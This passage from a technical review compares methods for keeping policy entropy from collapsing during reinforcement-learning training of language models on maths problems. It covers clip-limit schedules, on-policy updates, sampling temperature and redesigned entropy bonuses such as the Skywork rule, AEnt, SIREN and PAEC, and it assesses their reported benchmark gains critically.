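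Their own method makes the clip limits depend on a token's current probability, with a wide range for unlikely tokens and a narrow one for likely tokens. A uniformly higher upper limit also gives moderately likely tokens more room to rise, which can sharpen the distribution. The version in the table changes the limits during training:

1. In the first half, the upper limit starts out wide for unlikely tokens and gradually returns to the standard 0.2. This raises entropy early on.
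2. In the second half, the lower limit gradually widens for unlikely tokens. PPO can then push them further down, so entropy falls.

This schedule gave the best average on the maths model. Like the decaying entropy term in Ahmed and colleagues' grid world, it suggests that high entropy is most useful while the policy is still looking for solutions. However, the schedule requires choosing when to switch. Chen and colleagues tried switching after 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of training, and switching halfway worked best on validation problems. Switching early let entropy fall before it had risen far enough, while switching late made the policy converge too quickly in the second phase.

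### One update per batch

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step on a batch, because the policy is still the one that sampled the responses and every probability ratio equals 1. Strictly on-policy training takes only one step per batch, so Clip-Higher does nothing there. KL-Cov does little either, because its penalty on distance from the sampling policy has zero gradient until the policy moves. Clip-Cov and the methods from Wang and colleagues still work, since they choose tokens by their effect on entropy rather than by the ratio.

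Strictly on-policy training also reduces the need for other ways to keep entropy up. In He and colleagues' 7B runs without an entropy bonus, entropy fell much faster with several gradient steps per batch than with one. With two or four steps, test scores stopped improving consistently, while with one step they rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

Splitting a batch into several steps also leaves less data for each step, and the noisier gradients that result could have caused the damage. He and colleagues tested this with on-policy runs whose whole batch was as small as the data for one of those steps. Entropy didn't collapse, and the runs eventually overtook their multi-step counterparts. Entropy did collapse when they went over the same full-sized batch several times, and when they took four steps on a batch four times as large. The outdated responses therefore probably caused the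 collapse, rather than the amount of data per step.

Park and colleagues' analysis offers a partial explanation. Symmetric clipping lowers entropy on balance, and it takes effect only from the second step on each batch. Clip-Higher's success in the four-step runs is consistent with this. But clipping can't be the only cause, since Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall in a run without clipping. Taking more steps also lets the policy learn more from each batch, which lowers entropy too.

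Taking four steps per batch instead of one added almost no time. A thousand rounds took 118 hours with four steps and 116 with one, because generating the responses took more than three-quarters of the total. The drawback of one step is that the policy learns less from each batch, which is slow to generate. It also isn't always possible, because asynchronous systems keep generating responses while the policy is being updated, and some of the data is out of date by the time training uses it. He et al. studied Clip-Higher and the entropy bonus partly for such cases.

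### Sampling temperature

The sampling temperature changes which responses the policy learns from. The software divides the logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes about (0.86, 0.11, 0.03), and its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.48 nats. This makes a rare but correct step less likely to appear in the batch.

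He and colleagues compared temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 while training an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO and no KL penalty. The run at 0.6 started with lower entropy and learned more slowly. They tested both models at 0.6 on AIME 2025, so the difference came from training rather than from sampling during the test.

Both runs also used a self-adjusting entropy bonus, which held entropy at around 0.2 nats. The comparison therefore shows that a higher temperature can help a policy that already has a bonus, but not that it can replace the bonus. In separate on-policy runs on the 7B model, changing the number of prompts per batch from 16 to 64, or responses per prompt from 4 to 16, made no significant difference to entropy.

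## Redesigned entropy bonuses and how they compare

Some researchers have responded to the failures of the entropy bonus by redesigning it. They think rewarding the policy for entropy is sound, but that PPO's version fails because its coefficient stays fixed while training changes and because it computes entropy over the whole vocabulary at every position. Nearly all their tests used GRPO or a close variant on maths problems with verifiable rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

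### Adjusting the coefficient during training

After finding no constant coefficient that kept entropy steady, He and colleagues gave their Skywork models a rule that changes the coefficient at every training step. With $H_k$ as the entropy at step $k$ and $H^*$ as the target,

$$c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases} \qquad \alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le H^* \\ 0 & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases}$$

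Here $\alpha_k$ is the entropy coefficient that training actually uses. They set the target to 0.2 nats and the step size $\Delta$ to 0.005, and started $c$ at zero.

Ten steps in a row with entropy below the target bring the coefficient to 0.05, a hundred times the smallest constant value that had ruined the model. The adaptive bonus can use a coefficient this large because the target is only a lower limit on entropy. Once entropy passes the target, the bonus switches off, and optimizing the reward can bring entropy down again.

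In the printed formula, $c$ falls to −0.5 if entropy starts well above 0.2 and stays there for 100 steps. The policy would then be penalised for entropy when it needed more. The paper says elsewhere that the coefficient is never negative, so the software presumably keeps $c$ from falling below zero.

He and colleagues tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with no KL penalty and four gradient steps per batch, a setup in which entropy had collapsed without a bonus. The adaptive bonus prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy still fluctuated, and they advise against using the rule with that many steps per batch. They suspect the bonus was raising the probability of unintended tokens because it still covered the whole vocabulary.

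The adaptive bonus worked best with one or two steps per batch, where entropy stayed acceptably stable. But one-step training had done nearly as well without a bonus, so the bonus added little in that setting.

In a related experiment, He and colleagues kept the adaptive bonus on and varied the KL penalty in the second stage of training. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy moved rapidly back towards the reference model and its AIME 2024 score largely stopped improving, so they dropped the penalty. When another method maintains entropy, a KL penalty may do little on such tasks except pull the policy towards the reference model.

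Few experiments compare an adaptive coefficient directly with a fixed one. Yang and colleagues made this comparison using Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), which also varies the coefficient with problem difficulty and sets the entropy target from the model's starting entropy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.4% accuracy when trained with AER, 31.1% with a plain bonus and 30.3% with GRPO alone.

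### Leaving out unlikely tokens

Shen's method, AEnt, changes both the coefficient and the entropy. At each position it keeps a set $K$ of the most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the entropy of the result:

$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\sum_{j \in K} \pi_j}, \qquad \tilde{H} = -\sum_{i \in K} \tilde{\pi}_i \ln \tilde{\pi}_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ then moves to keep this "clamped" entropy within a band:

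$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \beta\max(\tilde{H}_{\text{low}} - \tilde{H},\, 0) - \beta\max(\tilde{H} - \tilde{H}_{\text{high}},\, 0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate of adjustment, not a KL coefficient. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the band ran from 0.15 to 0.24 nats, $\beta$ was 0.002, and $\lambda$ started at 0.002, with fixed limits of 0.0006 and 0.009. If entropy is 0.05 nats below the band, $\lambda$ rises by 0.0001 per step, fifty times more slowly than under the Skywork rule. Because the lower limit is above zero, some bonus remains even when entropy is above the band.

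The table shows average percentage accuracy on six maths benchmarks, calculated from Shen's scores. The objective has no KL penalty. "Plain bonus" means GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus and a fixed coefficient, which was 0.002 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Plain bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7,500 from MATH | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
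| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 40,000 from OpenR1-Math | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 6,144 from DeepMath | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

AEnt had the best average in all three settings, beating the plain bonus by 1.6 to 2.7 points. It also learned faster. On the first model, AEnt matched GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours, while the plain bonus took 49 and GRPO itself took 57. AEnt needed 69 GPU-hours to reach its own best score.

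Shen attributes the gains to a smaller set of tokens and a coefficient that responds to training, but the experiments don't clearly support either explanation.

In these experiments AEnt did not shrink the set of tokens much, since it dropped only the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. For a Qwen model that leaves about 100,000 tokens or more, and removing a third lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 nats to 11.5. The bias term in Shen's bound on how far a bonus can hold the policy back shrinks by about 3%. The dropped tokens also have almost no probability in a confident policy, so clamped and ordinary entropy are nearly the same until something flattens the distribution. But on the artificial task with 100,000 actions, Shen dropped at least 98% of them, and the clamped bonus helped in cases where the plain one didn't.

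The case for an adaptive coefficient rests partly on a run with a constant one, in which entropy was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after about step 200, and accuracy stopped improving. Yet when Shen compared AEnt with a version that used a constant coefficient, test scores were about the same. The constant version's entropy exploded midway through training, and its responses grew longer and repeated the same reasoning. The adaptive coefficient therefore saved tokens without making the answers more accurate. This ablation also shows that dropping a third of the vocabulary or less doesn't prevent entropy from exploding.

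Some of AEnt's lead may come from how Shen measured it. For each method, the table uses the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which inflates every method's score but favours one that keeps improving or fluctuates more. The individual benchmarks are also noisy. On AIME 2024, AEnt's lead over GRPO with the first model is three correct answers out of 120. AEnt also had a band, a cut-off and limits on the coefficient that differed between models, while the plain bonus had a single number.

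### Choosing where to reward entropy

Because much of a chain of reasoning is routine text, Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus to certain positions as well as certain tokens. Their method, SIREN, works in three steps:

1. At each position, it keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, and calculates the entropy over those tokens alone.
2. It ranks the positions in each response by this entropy and averages only over the highest. These tend to be words such as "To", "Once" and "Then", which set the direction of an argument.
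3. Instead of rewarding ever more entropy, it penalises the squared distance between this average, $\bar{H}$, and its value at the start of training, $H_a$.

The cut-off in the first step is far stricter than AEnt's. With a threshold of 0.8, the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) keeps two tokens, and its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.53 nats. The bonus gives no push to tokens in the tail. If one token already has a probability of 0.98, it is the only one kept, so the entropy and its gradient are both zero. SIREN can therefore slow the concentration of probability on one token, but it can't reverse it once that token is the only one kept.

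The squared penalty in the third step is an adaptive coefficient in another form. Its contribution to the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\nabla(\bar{H} - H_a)^2 = 2\beta\,(H_a - \bar{H})\,\nabla\bar{H}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This acts like a bonus whose coefficient grows as entropy falls below its starting value, reaches zero when entropy is back there, and turns negative above it.

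Yang and colleagues object that a hard cut-off between positions may throw away useful gradients. Their method, PAEC, gives every position a weight between 0 and 1, based on the score

$$s = \frac{H'}{\ln n} + 0.3 \cdot \frac{2p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

Here $H'$ is the entropy over the $n$ tokens that pass a probability threshold, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The second fraction equals 1 when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal and approaches 0 when one token dominates. A smooth function then turns scores into weights, which are highest for roughly the top fifth of positions. PAEC adds a bonus on the weighted average entropy, plus a penalty that applies only if that average falls below a set fraction of its starting value.

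Each team compared its method with a plain entropy bonus and with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit the updates on a few tokens. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. Both teams write the objective with a KL penalty. Each cell gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of a single answer and then of a majority vote over 8 to 32 answers.

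| Method | Jiang and colleagues, 7B | Yang and colleagues, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 44.2 / 48.7 | 30.3 / 35.5 |
| Plain bonus | 44.5 / 49.2 | 31.1 / 37.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 43.0 / 48.2 | 31.6 / 37.8 |
| KL-Cov | 44.5 / 49.5 | 31.6 / 37.8 |
| The team's own method | 46.1 / 54.6 | 32.7 / 41.6 |

For single answers, each new method beat the plain bonus by 1.6 points. The gains in majority voting were much larger, at 5.4 points for SIREN and 4.6 for PAEC, but they depend heavily on small competition sets. SIREN solved five more of 60 AIME problems than the plain bonus did, which accounts for more than half of its lead. PAEC solved about six more of 90, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of its lead.

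PAEC's ablation gives some support to choosing positions. Without the position weights, majority-vote accuracy fell by 3.3 points and single-answer accuracy by 0.7. Without the penalty for low entropy, the two fell by 2.8 and 1.5. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. When Yang and colleagues let the high weights spread to about 70% of positions, PAEC scored 30.6% on single answers and 36.6% on majority votes, slightly worse than the plain bonus. They also compared these settings on the same five benchmarks they used for the main results. A plain bonus with an equally carefully chosen coefficient might have closed some of PAEC's lead.

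### Adding entropy to the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration*, by Cheng and colleagues, is especially relevant to PPO because it tests its method on PPO as well as GRPO. It leaves the training objective alone and adds an entropy term to each token's advantage:

$$A' = A + \min\left(\alpha H,\ \frac{|A|}{2}\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ was 0.1 for PPO and 0.4 for GRPO. The cap of half the advantage ensures that the extra term never turns a penalty into a reward. The software treats $H$ as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient, and this separates the method from a true bonus. Leaving out clipping, the two gradients for a sampled token are

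$$\underbrace{A\,\nabla\ln\pi + c_2\nabla H}_{\text{entropy bonus}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{A'\,\nabla\ln\pi}_{\text{entropy in the advantage}}$$

Only the true bonus contains $\nabla H$, the direction that raises entropy. Unlike the true bonus, the shaped term vanishes when every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, because $|A|$ is then zero.

The paper explains that the method strengthens successful tokens at uncertain positions, which makes the policy more confident there. This explanation omits that the method also weakens the penalty on tokens with a negative advantage. If every sampled token at a position gets the same extra amount, the two effects cancel on average, just as subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average policy gradient.

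Any average effect must therefore come from the cap. At a position with 2 nats of entropy in GRPO, the cap mostly limits the bonus for failures if the model solves the problem one time in eight, because the successful responses then have the larger advantages. The average push towards the right answer grows by about 20%. If the model solves the problem seven times in eight, the push shrinks by about 20%. So in GRPO the method works partly by shifting emphasis from easy problems to hard ones, which has little to do with keeping the policy random.

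The measured entropy fits this account. After 2,000 steps of GRPO, the run with the shaped advantage had an entropy of 0.17 nats, half the baseline's 0.34. Both runs used Clip-Higher. Without it, entropy fell to 0.03.

The shaped advantage still raised Qwen2.5-7B's average single-answer accuracy over four maths benchmarks, from 33.0% to 36.4% with PPO and from 33.4% to 35.2% with GRPO. A plain bonus with GRPO averaged 34.3% and beat the shaped advantage on AIME 2024, 16.0% to 12.6%, although its entropy spiked after step 1,500. No PPO run used a plain bonus, so the PPO result shows only that the shaped advantage beats PPO with no bonus.

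The shaped advantage recovered only a third of the coverage that PPO lost. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.8% of MATH500 problems within 16 attempts. PPO lowered that to 68.4%, and the shaped advantage raised it to 75.2%.

### Several methods in one setup

Jin and colleagues ran the widest comparison, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems using GRPO with no KL penalty. All but one of the rows below use four gradient steps per batch. They tested the Skywork rule with entropy targets of 0.2 nats, as in the original, and 0.37 nats, the model's entropy before training. They also included a deliberately crude method that ignores randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, in the same proportion as Clip-Cov.

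Their own method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, doesn't use a bonus either. It multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight drops by 0.05 whenever entropy is below 0.2 and rises by the same amount otherwise. The idea came from two runs in which they left out some of the tokens. Entropy ended at 0.01 when they left out tokens with negative advantages, and at 0.88 when they left out tokens with positive advantages.

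The accuracy and pass@64 columns are averages over five maths benchmarks, and the last column is the average score on a coding test and an instruction-following test. All three are percentages.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Accuracy outside maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.20 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 |
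| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 |
| KL-Cov | 0.20 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 |
| Entropy in the advantage | 0.02 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 20.5 |
| Random clipping | 0.06 | 44.9 | 73.1 | 19.8 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 0.19 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 |

The team's own method had the highest accuracy, but it beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points and the shaped advantage, which did nothing to preserve entropy, by 0.1. Gaps this small could easily change in a repeated run. Plain GRPO did best outside maths. KL-Cov and the adaptive bonus with a target of 0.2 both raised entropy about tenfold and improved pass@64, but lowered accuracy.

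Clip-Cov had the highest pass@64, 4.6 points above GRPO. It solved 25 more problems than GRPO on MATH500 and 19 more on another large benchmark, so its lead doesn't depend on a few AIME problems. Random clipping matched Clip-Cov's accuracy but not its coverage, which suggests that which tokens are clipped matters for variety. Plain GRPO with one step per batch reached 74.4% on pass@64, higher than either version of the adaptive bonus.

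The comparison was a hard test for the adaptive bonus, because He and colleagues advise against using their rule with so many steps per batch. Tuning also mattered, since raising the target from 0.2 to 0.37 improved accuracy by 2.3 points, more than three times the winning method's lead over GRPO. Jin and colleagues tried three versions of their method, and the other two scored 44.9% and 45.1%. They left the plain fixed bonus out of the accuracy comparison, though they trained models with one elsewhere in the paper, so their results can't show whether adapting the coefficient works better than keeping it fixed.

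The choice of baseline mattered even more when they repeated part of the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method scored 21.6% on maths, slightly above GRPO with four steps per batch (21.4%) but below GRPO with one step per batch (26.0%).

Rankings also differ between teams. Putting entropy into the advantage beat GRPO by 1.8 points in the paper that proposed it and by 0.5 in Jin and colleagues' comparison, but it scored 0.7 points below the no-bonus baseline when Jiang and colleagues tested it against SIREN. Differences in models and training data may explain part of this. But each team that proposed a method found its own the most accurate on average, usually by less than three points, and a better-tuned baseline could plausibly explain a gap that small.
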